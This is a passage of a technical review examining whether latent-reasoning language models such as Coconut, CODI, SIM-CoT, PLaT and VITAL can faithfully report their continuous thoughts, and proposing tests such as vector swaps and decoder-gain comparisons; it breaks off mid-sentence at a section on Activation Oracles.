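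If a Coconut model answers with nonsense, an experimenter would therefore not know whether the model can't read its vectors or can't answer questions. A simple check is to ask it first about something stated in plain text, such as how many members the team started with.

### Letting the model continue in words

Coconut produces some words about its reasoning if a researcher ends the latent phase early, as Hao and colleagues did in Alex's problem. They tried stopping after each number of vectors from 0 to 6. After k vectors, the model should write the remaining steps, starting with step k + 1.

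In Tom's problem, the expected continuation after two vectors is "Every brimpus is a lempus". A model that starts there behaves as if it had already got from Tom to brimpus. In Alex's problem, the continuation shows that the most likely option has changed from lempus, which was slightly ahead after one vector, to rorpus. Rorpus follows from grimpus, so someone who has the question can work out that the most likely route now goes through grimpus.

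But that person filled in the earlier steps. Hao and colleagues score a partial path as correct if some valid explanation could complete it, so the steps inside the vectors count as correct even though no one has seen them. If two routes lead to brimpus, a continuation from brimpus fits both and doesn't show which one the model took.

The continuation may not depend on the vectors' contents either. At k = 0, the model writes the whole path from the question, so it can find the steps without any vectors. To begin at step 3, it only needs to know that it should skip two steps, which it could learn from the number of vectors alone. A researcher could test this by inserting two vectors from another problem before the end marker and checking whether the continuation changes. Little change seems likely on this task, since Aswal and colleagues found that transplanting a full set of vectors did not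 change the answer at all.

Early exit also changes the run it is meant to describe. The model works out step 3 in words instead of in a vector, and the result could differ. Cui and colleagues' Coconut model often skipped the missing steps and gave its answer. After the full latent phase, the model writes only the answer because no steps remain. Early exit shows the model's likely next step from a given point, which is useful for studying how its preferences develop. Describing the steps it has already taken would require another source.

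### Solving the problem again

No published experiment seems to have asked a Coconut or CODI model to describe its own vectors after answering, unless researchers had first trained it to do so, as in syvb's *Cocoracle*, a small project with GPT-2. Anyone who runs the experiment will face the problem of re-derivation. In the team problem, the numbers 3, 5 and 2 and the answer, 24, are still in the input, so the model could work out the steps again instead of reading them from its vectors.

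If a CODI model re-derives the solution when asked to describe its latent reasoning, its description could easily be better than that reasoning was. The Llama model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained in three modes solved many more arithmetic problems in writing than with continuous thoughts. Comparing its reports with the gold traces would therefore mostly measure how well it solves problems in writing.

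Wrong answers are more revealing than right ones. In the problem about Bailey's savings, an accurate report from Coconut on GPT-2 would include its mistake of adding 40 to 100. A model that solved the problem again might well subtract, get 60, and describe reasoning that doesn't lead to its original answer. This is only a partial safeguard, because the model can also see its answer of 140 and look for steps that lead to it.

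In *llms struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to do four tasks without writing any steps, then asked the models to explain their moves and state the rules. One task was an invented game on a four-by-four board, where a piece can capture only from a "hot" square and the hot squares form a checkerboard. The models learned to play it, but their accounts of the rules didn't improve to match, and they made up conditions, such as that the square between the two pieces must be hot.

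On the easiest task, sorting numbers into increasing order, both models often gave the right rule. But they could see the sorted list, and increasing order is the obvious guess. The researchers saw the same effect in a task where the model had to look up two numbers in a table, add them, and look up the sum in another table. The model often explained the rule correctly after training, but it had guessed the rule about as often before any training.

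These models had no continuous thoughts, and the questions were mostly about general rules, whereas the 8 and the 16 are values from a single run. One reader also thought that stronger reasoning models would do much better. Still, the tasks resemble latent reasoning in the relevant way, because the models computed their answers without writing out the computation.

### What ordinary models can report about themselves

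To rule out re-derivation, researchers can put something into a model that it couldn't have worked out from its input. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's internal vectors on a prompt written in capital letters, subtracted its vectors on a control prompt, and added the difference to the model's internal states during an unrelated conversation. In that conversation, the prompt explained that someone might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model noticed one.

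Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected pattern and connected it with loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its reply, so it could not have inferred the concept from text the injection had already affected. With the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, and that much of the rest of the description, such as calling the pattern "overly intense", may be made up.

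Another of the experiments is closer to a report after the fact. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply as if the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional if Lindsey also injected a "bread" vector into its states from before the reply. Lindsey concludes that the model consults its earlier internal states when it answers such a question, as it would have to do to describe continuous thoughts. The experiment also shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong, since the model had not chosen the word.

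Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different description. It must be internal, so the model can't have inferred it from text it had already written. Finally, the model must represent the state as a state, and not just translate it into words. The last condition matters for claims about awareness, but a user of CODI wouldn't need it. If the vector holds 8 and the model writes "8" because of that, the translation is already useful.

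Lindsey's internality condition is not enough for continuous thoughts, because a model can also infer its steps from the question. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) use a broader condition, privileged access, which requires that the report could not be produced from the input alone. They found that earlier experiments fail it. In one, a Llama model learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from its hidden states as it read short descriptions of people's actions. A simple classifier that saw only the word embeddings did as well. When Singh and colleagues built labels that no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

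Concept injection does meet the condition, but Singh and colleagues doubt what it shows. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The models seem to detect that something is unusual without identifying its source. A CODI model would need to identify the source, to tell a 16 that was in its vectors from a 16 that it has just worked out from the question. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's own models because outside researchers have no access to their internals.

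*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found that eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters did no better than chance at reporting changes to their own computation. Ferrara altered part of a model's computation in some runs, left it alone in matched runs, and asked the model each time whether anything had changed. The score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored 0.5007. A linear probe on the same internal states detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the information was present. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes made no mistakes on 200 test runs.

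Before that fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B had given the same yes-or-no answer every time. Only its stated confidence varied, and this separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The model's habit of giving one fixed answer may partly explain the null result. Ferrara's questions are also easier in one respect than the one about continuous thoughts, because the model only has to notice a change, not describe what a state contained. Ferrara has not yet scored the part of the experiment that asks what the alteration removed.

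Other evidence is more favourable. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were better than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues, however, found that models' judgments about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. The survey calls the evidence mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that the most capable models available have information about their own tendencies that an outside observer can't infer. But a model could have this information without remembering the steps of a particular run.

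The wording of a request can also shape the report. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four frontier models an impossible task and had them rate their own distress from 1 to 7 with every action. According to its description, one tool would reset the model's "processing state" to baseline, but it did nothing. After the models used it, their distress ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible. The tool's description accounted for most of the effect. Similarly, a latent-reasoning model asked to "list the steps you considered" may produce a list because the request implies that there were steps.

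### Swapping the vectors

The most direct way to test a report is to give the model another problem's vectors and see which problem the report describes. For example, problem A could be the team problem, with intermediate values 8 and 16. In problem B, a team has 4 members and recruits 6 more, and each member then recruits 3 people. The intermediate values are 10 and 30, and the answer is 40.

1. Run the model on B and save everything it computes in the latent phase.
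2. Run it on A, but insert the saved material from B.
3. Write A's correct answer, 24, into the output. If the model gave its own answer, it might say 40, and the report could then work backwards from that.
4. Ask the model for the intermediate results and check whether it gives 8 and 16 or 10 and 30.

The result depends on what the researcher inserts. If the researcher inserts only the six input vectors, the layers process them again with question A in the context and may mix A's numbers back in. Inserting the keys and values from every layer carries over everything that B's latent phase computed. The two versions test slightly different things, so it would be worth running both.

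A third problem serves as a control. It has 2 members, 6 recruits and 2 more recruits each, so its intermediate values are again 8 and 16, and inserting its vectors should leave the report unchanged. If the report becomes incoherent, vectors from another problem are disrupting the model and the main result means little.

Here is how the results might look for two imaginary models, each tested on 200 pairs of problems. All the numbers are invented.

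| Model and vectors | Reports A's values | Reports B's values | Reports neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, A's own vectors | 170 | 2 | 28 |
| Model 1, B's vectors | 166 | 4 | 30 |
| Model 2, A's own vectors | 150 | 2 | 48 |
| Model 2, B's vectors | 44 | 118 | 38 |

With its own vectors, model 1 gives the right values 85% of the time and model 2 only 75%, so model 1 looks like the better reporter. The swap reverses that ranking. A simple score is the share of reports that follow B after the swap, minus the share that mention B's values anyway:

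Model 1: 4/200 − 2/200 = 1 percentage point
Model 2: 118/200 − 2/200 = 58 percentage points

Model 1 almost certainly solves the problem again each time. Model 2 reads its vectors on most problems but still follows the question in 44 cases. Its plain accuracy is lower because its descriptions also reflect mistakes and omissions in those vectors.

The swap can only work if the vectors differ between problems. The chess model had almost the same vectors for every board, so even an honest report could not reflect the swap. Researchers should first use the logit lens or a probe to check that the 10 and the 30 can be read from B's vectors. CODI on Llama-3.2-1B is a good candidate, because patching has already shown that the values in its third and fifth vectors affect its answers.

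If a vector holds several candidates, a researcher could also swap in a vector with the same names in different proportions, such as grimpus at 0.5 and lempus at 0.3 where the original had grimpus at 0.3 and lempus at 0.5. The weights in the model's report should then reverse too. This test only works if the report includes weights, because the names are the same in both vectors.

### Comparing with a reporter that has no vectors

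A report should get credit only for information beyond what the question and answer provide. Testing this requires a second reporter that sees only the question and answer. The obvious choice is the same model with its latent phase removed. Another option is to keep the six latent positions but fill them with average vectors, so that the input keeps its familiar form. A stronger model should be included too. Ferrara proposes comparing the report with the best of three observers (the same model, a stronger one, and a classifier trained for the purpose), but the published experiments include only the first.

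Both reporters then describe how the model reached its answer, and the researcher compares their descriptions with what was in the vectors. The gold trace is a poor standard because the second reporter can reproduce it. An outside readout, such as the steps that Dilgren and Wiegreffe verified by forward chaining, is better.

The useful test problems are those that can be solved by more than one route. In one problem, Coconut probably added 36, 40 and 46 in a single step, whereas the dataset's gold trace first adds 36 and 40 to get 76. A reporter without access to the latent vectors would probably include the 76, and most readers would accept it. A model with access to its vectors should leave it out. If the model's reports identify the route actually taken no more often than the other reporter's do, they contain nothing that couldn't have been guessed without the vectors.

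People or models that grade reports by how convincing they sound won't catch this. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to tell whether written reasoning reflects what a model did. On a Qwen3 model, a language model that read only the text averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.58 over five datasets, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used the Qwen3 model's internal states averaged 0.75.

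If an outside readout such as the logit lens is the standard, a correct report will count as wrong when the lens misses something the model can report. The swap avoids this problem because it only tests whether the report changes with the vectors.

### Editing the question

A researcher can change a number in the question to test whether the report, the vectors and the answer remain consistent with each other. If the team starts with 4 members instead of 3, the intermediate values become 9 and 18 and the answer becomes 27. The researcher reruns the model from the start, reads the new vectors, and asks for a new report.

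If the model reports 9 and 18, that proves little on its own, because it would report the same numbers if it solved the problem again. The informative cases are those where the report and the vectors disagree. If the vectors still show 8 and the model reports 9, the report didn't come from the vectors.

ProsQA produces many such cases, because a fully trained Coconut usually kept its old answer when Jin and colleagues redirected the path. If the model still answers lempus after the edit to Tom's problem, any chain of steps it offers will either end at something other than lempus or contain a link that the question doesn't state.

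*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* and other work on the vectors themselves did not test a model's own descriptions of its latent thoughts, but *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) ran a related experiment on decoded thoughts. It pairs questions with edited twins that have a different intermediate value, and its method turns continuous thoughts into text with a decoder trained and fixed in advance. The decoded text usually contained the twin's value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than it did for methods whose thoughts researchers read through the output layer. In a separate test of the decoded text, all the intermediate results appeared in the right order for about half the questions. This text isn't a self-report because it comes from a trained decoder, but the same twin questions could be used to test self-reports.

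Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons to distrust tests that edit a model's input. A model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, and a change as small as a comma can alter its answer. An edit may also make the text unnatural, so that the model reacts to the odd wording rather than the change in meaning. Researchers can address most of these problems by repeating each run, adding edits that leave the answer unchanged, as Jin and colleagues did, and asking for the report in several wordings.

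### Asking whether the vectors mattered

On some problems, the model should report that its latent phase made no difference. Testing whether it does so correctly requires knowing whether the vectors mattered on each problem. One way to find out is to replace them with average vectors and see whether the answer changes. A less invasive way is to use a model that can also answer directly, such as the one Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained in three modes. If it gives the same answer with and without a latent phase, the vectors probably weren't needed.

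The researcher then asks the model whether its answer would have been the same without the latent phase, and compares the replies with the results. Plain accuracy is misleading here. In Chang and colleagues' models, removing the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, so a model that always replied "it made no difference" would be right 89.3% of the time without looking at anything. A better score is

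H − F

where H is the share of problems on which the vectors mattered and the model says so, and F is the share on which they didn't matter but the model says they did. A model that always gives the same reply scores 0, whichever reply it is.

This test needs one model with enough problems where the answer depends on the vectors and enough where it doesn't. The ProsQA models are unsuitable because Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that their answers hardly depend on the vectors. The larger Coconut models that Zhang and colleagues tested on exam questions are also unsuitable, because disturbing the vectors rarely changed their answers. GPT-2 on arithmetic offers a better mix, but the labels are still uncertain, because the vectors may have contributed to an answer that stays the same without them.

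A modest-sounding reply deserves no more trust than a confident one. In the experiment with the invented board game, gpt-oss-20b kept saying it didn't know the rules after it had learned to play by them. When a model says the vectors did nothing, that counts as evidence only if it says so on the problems where they did nothing and not on the others.

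## Training a decoder along with the continuous thoughts

Coconut and CODI have no text targets for their continuous thoughts, but several newer methods train a decoder to turn the thoughts into text while training the thoughts.

### SIM-CoT: each vector has to produce its step

*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix a training problem in Coconut. On school arithmetic, accuracy rose as the number of latent steps increased to four, but with five, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. In a collapsed model, the vectors were almost copies of one another, with an average distance of 4.2 between them, compared with 28.3 in a five-step model that trained normally. The logit lens decoded the collapsed vectors into numbers but hardly any operators. Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of a text target for the latent steps.

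They add a decoder, a second language model with the same architecture as the main one. For step k, the decoder receives the continuous thought z_k and has to write the k-th step of the gold trace. It doesn't receive the question or the other vectors. In the team problem, it would have to write "8 × 2 = 16" from the second vector alone. Its loss is

L_step = −Σ_k Σ_t log P_decoder(y_(k,t) | z_k, y_(k,1), …, y_(k,t−1))

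where y_(k,t) is the t-th token of step k. This is the standard next-token loss with a vector in place of a prompt. The full objective is a weighted sum of L_step and the usual loss on the final answer. The decoder's errors flow back through z_k into the main model, which therefore learns to produce vectors that determine the text of the step. For arithmetic, each step gets two vectors, as in Coconut. After training, the researchers drop the decoder, so the model answers as quickly as before, and they reattach it only to read the vectors.

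The effect on arithmetic accuracy, in per cent, depends on the method underneath:

| Model and base method | Without the decoder | With the decoder | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

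Coconut gains eight or nine points, and CODI gains between one and three. Coconut with the decoder beats written reasoning on GPT-2, but written reasoning is still well ahead on the two largest models.

For CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the one-billion-parameter decoder with versions of three and eight billion parameters lowered accuracy to 50.4% and 50.0%, below the 52.7% reached by training with no decoder. The researchers suspect that the small decoder works better because it starts from the same model and so shares its vector format.

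In Wei and colleagues' main example, a farmer has 120 watermelons. The decoder turns the four steps' vectors into 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, 3/4 × 84 = 63, and 84 − 63 = 21, the answer. Once the model reaches its answer, any remaining vectors repeat it, and the figures leave those out. All the examples they show end in correct answers, so it is hard to tell what the decoder would write when the model gets the answer wrong.

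*CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for questions about images. Its eight-billion-parameter model produces three vectors, and a small decoder has to write the next part of the reasoning from each one. The model averaged 79.1% over eight benchmarks, compared with 75.7% with written reasoning. One of CoLT's other losses, as written, can change only the decoder. Yet adding that loss alone raised the main model's accuracy by 5.7 points on a subset of the benchmarks, so either the formula or the explanation is incomplete. The only evidence that people can read the vectors is two worked examples, which add little to SIM-CoT's.

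### What the decoder supplies from its own knowledge

A decoder has more room to embellish when it writes sentences than when it writes an equation such as 120 − 36 = 84, as a method called Discrete Latent Reasoning shows. The method, from Chang, Liu and colleagues' *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026), renders written solutions as images, compresses each image with a document-reading model, and replaces every resulting vector with the nearest of 10,000 stored codes. The codes become extra tokens in a language model's vocabulary, and the model learns to write a few of them before its answer. On school arithmetic, it uses about six codes in place of about 120 tokens of written reasoning. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model solves 62.2% of the problems this way, compared with 83.1% using written reasoning. The codes are discrete, so they aren't strictly continuous thoughts, but the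 decoder's task is the same. It reads the sequence of codes, without the question, and writes out the reasoning.

In one test problem, James runs 3 sprints of 60 meters, 3 times a week. The decoder's calculations were correct, 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, but it gave the distances in miles instead of meters. In another, Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for 5 hours of overtime. The decoder again calculated correctly, 40 × 10 = 400 and 5 × 12 = 60, but said that Ethan earned the money.

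The decoder makes these errors because it chooses each word according to P(word | codes, words so far). A sentence about wages needs a subject, and if the codes contain nothing about the name, this probability reduces to P(word | words so far), which reflects only the texts the decoder trained on. The decoder then writes a name that is common in those texts. The solutions it trained on don't contain blanks, so it never learned to leave one. The invented name appears next to numbers that did come from the codes, and a reader can't tell from the sentence which parts were invented.

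Chang, Liu and colleagues call these errors trivial, which seems fair for names, but the numbers can be wrong too. In a harder problem, Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90. It will yield 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each, and costs $3 a year to look after. The question is how many years it will take before he earns money. The model correctly answered 1, but the decoder wrote 90 × 1.5 = 135, then 135 × 12. The first step multiplies the cost of the tree by the price of a lemon, and the calculation doesn't lead to 1. The researchers attribute this to noise in reconstructing unusual numbers, and they describe the codes as a "reliable causal carrier of the computation graph." The examples don't support a claim that strong, because none of them involves changing a code to see whether the answer changes.

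SIM-CoT's decoder can do the same kind of gap-filling when it writes equations. Once it has written "120 − 36 =", it can calculate 84 without getting it from the vector. During training, it also receives the correct earlier tokens of the step, so the loss strongly rewards a vector for containing 120, the minus sign and 36, but barely rewards it for containing 84. Readers therefore can't conclude from a decoded 84 that the vector contained it.

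A researcher could separate the two sources by running the decoder twice, once on the real vector z and once on an average vector z̄ from many problems, and comparing the probabilities of each word:

gain = log2 [P(word | z, words so far) / P(word | z̄, words so far)]

With invented probabilities for the second step of the team problem, the result might look like this:

| Word | With the real vector | With the average vector | Gain in bits |
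|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 5.5 |
| × | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| = | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

Here the 8, the 2 and most of the choice of operator come from the vector, and the decoder adds the 16. "Ethan" would have a gain near zero. Printing only the high-gain words would make the readout less fluent but more faithful to the vector.

### PLaT: reading without disturbing the reasoning

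*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLaT (Planning with Latent Thoughts). Unlike SIM-CoT, PLaT needs its decoder when it answers, because the decoder writes all the text, including the answer. A second part, the planner, produces the vectors. It starts from the last hidden state of the question, passes it through a small network and uses the result as its next input, much as CODI does.

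In the main version, each vector stands for eight tokens of the gold trace. The cut can fall anywhere, so one vector may cover the end of one equation and the start of the next. The decoder receives a single vector and writes up to eight tokens from it, which gives a whole text the probability

P(text | question) = Π_k P_decoder(y_k | z_k)

where y_k is the k-th piece of text. Training raises this probability for the gold trace and the answer, and as in SIM-CoT, the decoder's errors shape the vectors. Wang, Peng and colleagues also tried letting the decoder see the question and the earlier vectors. Accuracy on a single attempt fell from 36.2% to 31.6%, so keeping the question from the decoder, which makes its text better evidence about the vectors, had no cost in accuracy.

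The decoded text never goes back into the planner, so decoding the vectors for a given question does not change them, whereas ending Coconut's latent phase early changes the run.

The drawback is that a mistake in the text doesn't affect the reasoning. If the decoder wrote "8 × 2 = 15" for the team problem, the planner would continue from the same vectors, and the answer could still be 24. Training pulls the vectors towards the gold text, but nothing keeps the reasoning and the text consistent after training. Wang, Peng and colleagues warn that a fluent readout may not describe the computation behind an answer and should not be treated as a verified explanation.

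PLaT also pays for its design in accuracy. The table gives the share of school problems that versions of Llama-3.2-1B solved, in per cent, with one sampled answer and with at least one correct answer among 128:

| Method | One answer | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| PLaT | 36.2 | 80.6 |
| CODI | 54.6 | 72.4 |
| Written chain of thought | 50.0 | 93.2 |

PLaT's 128 answers all come from decoding the same vectors, because only the decoder is random. On one problem, the most probable decoding of a vector gave −10, while a random sample from the same vector gave the correct answer, 10. The high score in the last column is useful only if there is a way to pick the correct answer from the 128. On harder competition problems, the best PLaT model scored 2.5% with one answer and 44.8% with 128, compared with 16.2% and 77.7% for written reasoning.

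On GPT-2, PLaT took about 238 milliseconds per problem, similar to CODI. Written reasoning took 350 milliseconds and Coconut took 101. For this measurement, the decoder only checked whether each vector began the phrase "The answer is" and skipped the rest of the text if it didn't. Decoding every vector in full would take longer.

### VITAL: words that the model has to use

In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach to PLaT. In their method, VITAL, the model itself occasionally writes a word during its latent phase, without a separate decoder, and that word becomes part of its input.

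A small network called a gate makes the choice at each position, using the current hidden state h_t:

p_gate = σ(W_2 ReLU(W_1 h_t))

W_1 and W_2 are learned matrices, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If p_gate is at least 0.5, the model picks a word as usual and takes the word's embedding as its next input. Otherwise it takes h_t itself, as in Coconut.

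To teach the model when to write, Zhou and colleagues score every token of a gold trace with LLMLingua-2, an existing tool that rates how important each token is. In each step, they keep the top 20% of tokens, which they call anchors, and replace each run of other tokens with one continuous thought. One problem asks how much longer a car must drive to cover 1,000 miles at 80 miles an hour if it has already driven for 6 hours. The gold trace is 80 × 6 = 480, 1000 − 480 = 520, 520 / 80 = 6.5. The training version is one continuous thought, "× 6", two thoughts, "− 480", two more thoughts, and "6.5". The loss covers the anchors, the answer and the gate's choices. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that are correct and short.

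Over four arithmetic tests, VITAL on GPT-2 averaged 42.4%, against 38.7% for the best fully latent method in the comparison. On Llama-3.2-1B, it averaged 49.1% against 46.7%. The paper reports these as relative gains of 9.6% and 5.1%, which are 3.7 and 2.4 percentage points. Written reasoning still scored 2.8 points higher than VITAL on GPT-2 and 3.7 points higher on Llama-3.2-1B, but it used around 25 tokens, while VITAL used nine, counting its vectors.

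The comparison probably overstates VITAL's advantage. Zhou and colleagues retrained the older methods and got 24.6% for CODI on GPT-2 arithmetic, where Aswal and colleagues and Wei and colleagues each got about 42%. Their retrained SIM-CoT scored 33.1%, compared with the 44.8% its developers reported. VITAL scored 38.8% on that test, below the other groups' figures for both methods. The 50-hour cap on training may have lowered the older methods' scores.

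There is better evidence that the written words take part in the reasoning. When the researchers added random noise to the Llama model's hidden states, VITAL lost less accuracy than Coconut, presumably because a written word gives the model a clean input again. On a larger Qwen model, accuracy also depended on which tokens became anchors, which it shouldn't if the words did nothing. Keeping the most important tokens gave an average of 65.4%, random tokens 64.1%, and the least important ones 62.1%, almost the same as Coconut's 62.0%.

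When a model reasons in written text, a researcher can also change "− 480" to "− 490" mid-run and let the model continue, to see whether the answer depends on that number. This test is impossible in PLaT because the text never enters the reasoning. A researcher would have to change a vector instead and see whether the text and the answer change together.

But VITAL's words give only a sparse description of the model's reasoning. In the car problem, a reader sees "× 6", "− 480" and "6.5", and has to guess what the model subtracted the 480 from. The gate learned its choices from a tool that rates words in finished texts and doesn't take the vectors into account, so a stretch without words can contain just as much reasoning as one with them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be less transparent than ordinary written reasoning.

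### Does the decoder recite the textbook?

The text in all these methods comes from training on gold traces, but it affects the model in different ways:

| Method | What writes the text | Does the text loss shape the vectors? | Does the text enter later reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-CoT | A decoder, dropped in use | Yes | No |
| PLaT | A decoder, which also writes the answer | Yes | No |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning | A decoder | Yes while building the codes, no while the model learns to write them | No |
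| VITAL | The model itself | Yes, through the anchors and the answer | Yes |

A decoder that can't see the question has no way of knowing that the team problem involves an 8 and a 2, or that Tom is a terpus, unless the vectors contain these details. If it repeatedly gets them right, the vectors must contain them. But the decoder was trained on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, so it can supply the form of the step and whatever follows from the details, such as the 16, however the model actually reasoned.

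Defenders of these methods can also argue that in SIM-CoT and PLaT, the text loss trains the vectors too, so training itself produces the match between text and vector. For example, in a problem whose gold trace first computes 36 + 40 = 76, Coconut on GPT-2 probably added 36, 40 and 46 in one step. SIM-CoT would push the model to put 36 + 40 in one vector and 76 + 46 in the next. A decoder that writes "36 + 40 = 76" might therefore be wrong about Coconut but right about a model trained with SIM-CoT, because the training has changed the model's reasoning to fit the description.

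That reply shows that the vectors contain the steps, but not that the answer depends on them. A model can lower L_step by storing the textbook steps in its vectors, and lower the answer loss by computing the answer directly from the question. No term in SIM-CoT's objective makes the answer depend on the steps. PLaT ties the answer to the vectors more closely, since its decoder can write the answer only from a vector. But its planner has access to the question at every position, so the vector containing the answer doesn't have to depend on the earlier vectors.

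On ProsQA, a SIM-CoT model seems to do something like this. Its accuracy hardly changed when Cui and colleagues added noise much larger than the vectors at the end of the latent phase, or when they removed the vectors. A decoder could read a perfect path to lempus out of such a model while the answer came from elsewhere. Similarly, Jin and colleagues' text targets made Coconut more responsive to changes in the path, but still far less responsive than written reasoning.

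In arithmetic, the noise noticeably lowered the accuracy of every latent method, so a decoded step there is more likely to have affected the answer. SIM-CoT's gains over Coconut also suggest that its vectors help produce the answer. But part of those gains could come from training on gold traces, which can also improve a model's direct answers, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe found for ProsQA.

Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts. Their strongest example is CoLaR, which trains each vector to match the average of several consecutive tokens of the written reasoning. Without its vectors, CoLaR got almost no arithmetic problems right and fell to about 50% on ProsQA, which is chance. But they also class SIM-CoT as strongly supervised, and on ProsQA it behaved like Coconut and CODI, so a text target alone evidently doesn't make a model rely on its vectors.

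Discrete Latent Reasoning adds a reward during reinforcement learning, which the main model earns when a second, fixed model solves the problem given the question and the decoded text. This raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.3% on a four-billion-parameter model. The reward favors text that helps a reader solve the problem, but such text doesn't necessarily describe the main model's reasoning. The second model also receives the question, so it may succeed without much help from the text.

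Its decoder doesn't always repeat the reference solution. For James's sprints, the dataset's solution computes 3 × 3 = 9 sprints and then 9 × 60 = 540 meters, whereas the decoder multiplied 3 by 60 and then by 3. The model may have calculated in that order, or the decoder may have put the three numbers in that order itself, and one example isn't enough to tell which.

Wrong answers would be the best test, but the published examples contain few of them. These decoders were trained only on correct solutions, so some errors should be easier to see than others. In the problem about Bailey's savings, Coconut added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. The equation 100 + 40 = 140 is correct arithmetic, so a decoder could write it if the vector contained it. If a model calculated 8 × 2 as 15, the decoder would probably write 16, because its training data contained almost no false equations, and the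 description would hide the mistake.

### One gold step per vector

Suppose a problem's solution is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540, and half of the gold traces for problems like it begin with 3 × 3 = 9 while the other half begin with 3 × 60 = 180. The question doesn't determine which step comes first, so SIM-CoT's loss is lowest when the decoder gives each a probability of one half. A vector trained this way can encode both steps, and repeated sampling from the decoder will produce both.

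Trouble starts at the next vector. It has to allow for 9 × 60 = 540 and 180 × 3 = 540, and because the decoder reads it separately, the choice made for the first step has no influence on the second. Sampling each step independently gives four combinations, each with a probability of one quarter:

| First step | Second step | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 × 60 = 540 | Yes |
| 3 × 3 = 9 | 180 × 3 = 540 | No |
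| 3 × 60 = 180 | 9 × 60 = 540 | No |
| 3 × 60 = 180 | 180 × 3 = 540 | Yes |

Half of the decoded solutions would contain an unexplained number, even if both vectors were perfectly accurate. PLaT has the same weakness, because its formula multiplies separate probabilities for each piece of text. A decoder that reads all the vectors together and continues from the text it has already written, as in Discrete Latent Reasoning, could keep to one route, but each decoded solution would still show only that route.

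Wang, Peng and colleagues sampled ten readings of each PLaT vector and found an average of 4.6 different texts, of which a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged 4.3 acceptable. Near the end of the reasoning, PLaT still had 3.5 different readings per vector, compared with 1.9 for a model that writes its steps. However, the count treats any difference in wording as a different text, and the judge accepts eight-token fragments unless they are nonsense or contain a complete equation that is false. The researchers say the variety doesn't establish different solution strategies or superposition, meaning several paths in one vector.

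The supervision may even reduce the number of candidates. Cui and colleagues found that strongly supervised methods relied less on shortcuts but kept fewer possible steps in each vector, as one would expect if supervision repeatedly trains each vector to represent one particular step. VITAL narrows the options differently, because writing a word commits the model to it, and any alternative remains only in the surrounding hidden states. Wei and colleagues leave branching paths to future work.

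A decoder could learn to express several paths at once if its target text listed them. The target for the first vector in the example might be "3 × 3 = 9 with weight 0.5, or 3 × 60 = 180 with weight 0.5". None of these methods trains on such a list. The weights would also have to describe the model's own vector, so they would need a source other than the dataset, which only records how often solutions start in each way.

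## Training a model to answer questions about its own vectors

SIM-CoT's decoder writes only the next step of a solution, and training on its errors changes the vectors it reads. Another line of work leaves the vectors unchanged and trains a language model to answer plain-language questions about them. Researchers developed this approach for the hidden states of ordinary language models, called activations.

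### Activation Oracles

In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended an earlier method called LatentQA, in which a language model receives activations as part of its prompt. Asking one question takes four steps:

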